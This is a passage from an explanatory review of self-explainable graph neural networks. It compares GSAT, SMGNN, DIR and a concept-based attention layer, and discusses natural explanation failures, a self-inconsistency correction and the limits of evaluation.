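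### Failures without an attacker

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. The table compares GSAT with SMGNN, a model from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) that penalises the size of the selection. The last column gives examples from individual training runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
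|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59% | One red or one blue node |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes for one class, nothing for the other |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Mutagenic molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 65% | Individual atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |
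| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |

The clearest natural failures come from SMGNN and from DIR, a model that selects a fixed share of the nodes. At 10%, DIR often highlighted commas and full stops in sentences. GSAT's failures were milder because a single red node is at least relevant to the count, although the explanation omits all the others that the model depends on. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations for the molecules are hard to judge by eye.

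In some of SMGNN's runs on the digits, its scores were too low to select any node, so Azzolin and colleagues stretched each graph's scores to cover the range from 0 to 1. Some of the highlighted background may therefore reflect tiny differences between low scores. Even so, the experiments show that selecting a subgraph and predicting accurately from it do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Penalties and repeated explanations

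Tai and colleagues discuss this work without disputing it, and attribute the failure to penalising explanation size too strongly. In their own test of SMGNN on BA-2motifs, accuracy was about 95% to 97% under weaker penalties and fell to 81% under the strongest. Penalties can also be too weak, which leaves irrelevant edges in the explanation.

They study a related problem called self-inconsistency. If a self-explainable GNN runs again on its own explanation, some edges get different scores. The cause is again message passing, because changing the weights of nearby edges changes the representations from which the model computes each score. The scores of edges in the planted answer usually stay stable, so Tai and colleagues lower the scores of unstable edges:

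$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores in the first and second run, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score. The correction raised the AUROC in all 16 tested combinations of model and dataset, for example from 0.907 to 0.922 for GSAT on molecules with benzene rings. It adds only 4% to 6% to the running time.

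This correction wouldn't expose the green node in RBGV. If the model runs again on the green node alone, red and blue tie at zero, and the extractor selects the green node again, so the explanation is perfectly consistent.

The two groups also disagree about evaluation. Tai and colleagues rely mainly on planted and human-provided answers, because fidelity measures test models on unfamiliar graphs and can favour explanations with redundant edges. They say earlier work verified that the answers in their datasets match what the models use. That is a reasonable defence for those models, but Azzolin and colleagues' coloured digits show that the match has to be checked for each new model.

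### Attention between concepts

In their Concept Graph Convolution, Magister and Liò use attention more cautiously, as one of several readable parts of a layer. The layer describes each node by a concept vector, a list of numbers that sum to one and show how strongly the node belongs to each learned concept, such as "top of a house". It computes GAT-style attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from these vectors and mixes them with the fixed weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ of a GCN:

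$$w_{ij} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{A}_{ij} + \gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

The learned number $\gamma$ is meant to show how much the layer relies on neighbouring concepts rather than on graph structure. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, an edge with a fixed weight of 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.5 gets a combined weight of 0.44. Magister and Liò kept the fixed weights because attention alone didn't capture the graph structure well in early experiments.

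They also chose static attention because one ranking for all receiving nodes is easier to interpret. Each concept contributes a single learned number to a neighbour's score, so a user can read the ranking as a list of concepts. In a GAT, the ranking depends on a mixture of features that may have no name.

Because a penalty pulls $\gamma$ towards 0.8, a value near 0.8 may reflect the penalty more than the data. The standard version of the layer sends a mixture of concept vectors and ordinary representations, so its messages contain information that the concepts don't show. A "pure" version sends only concepts. In both versions, a node's concepts after the first layer already depend on its neighbours, so a large weight on a node can still reflect features from elsewhere in the graph. Magister and Liò evaluate the layer by its accuracy, by how well the concepts predict the label and by inspecting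 the concepts. None of these evaluations measures whether removing the edges with the largest weights would change a prediction.
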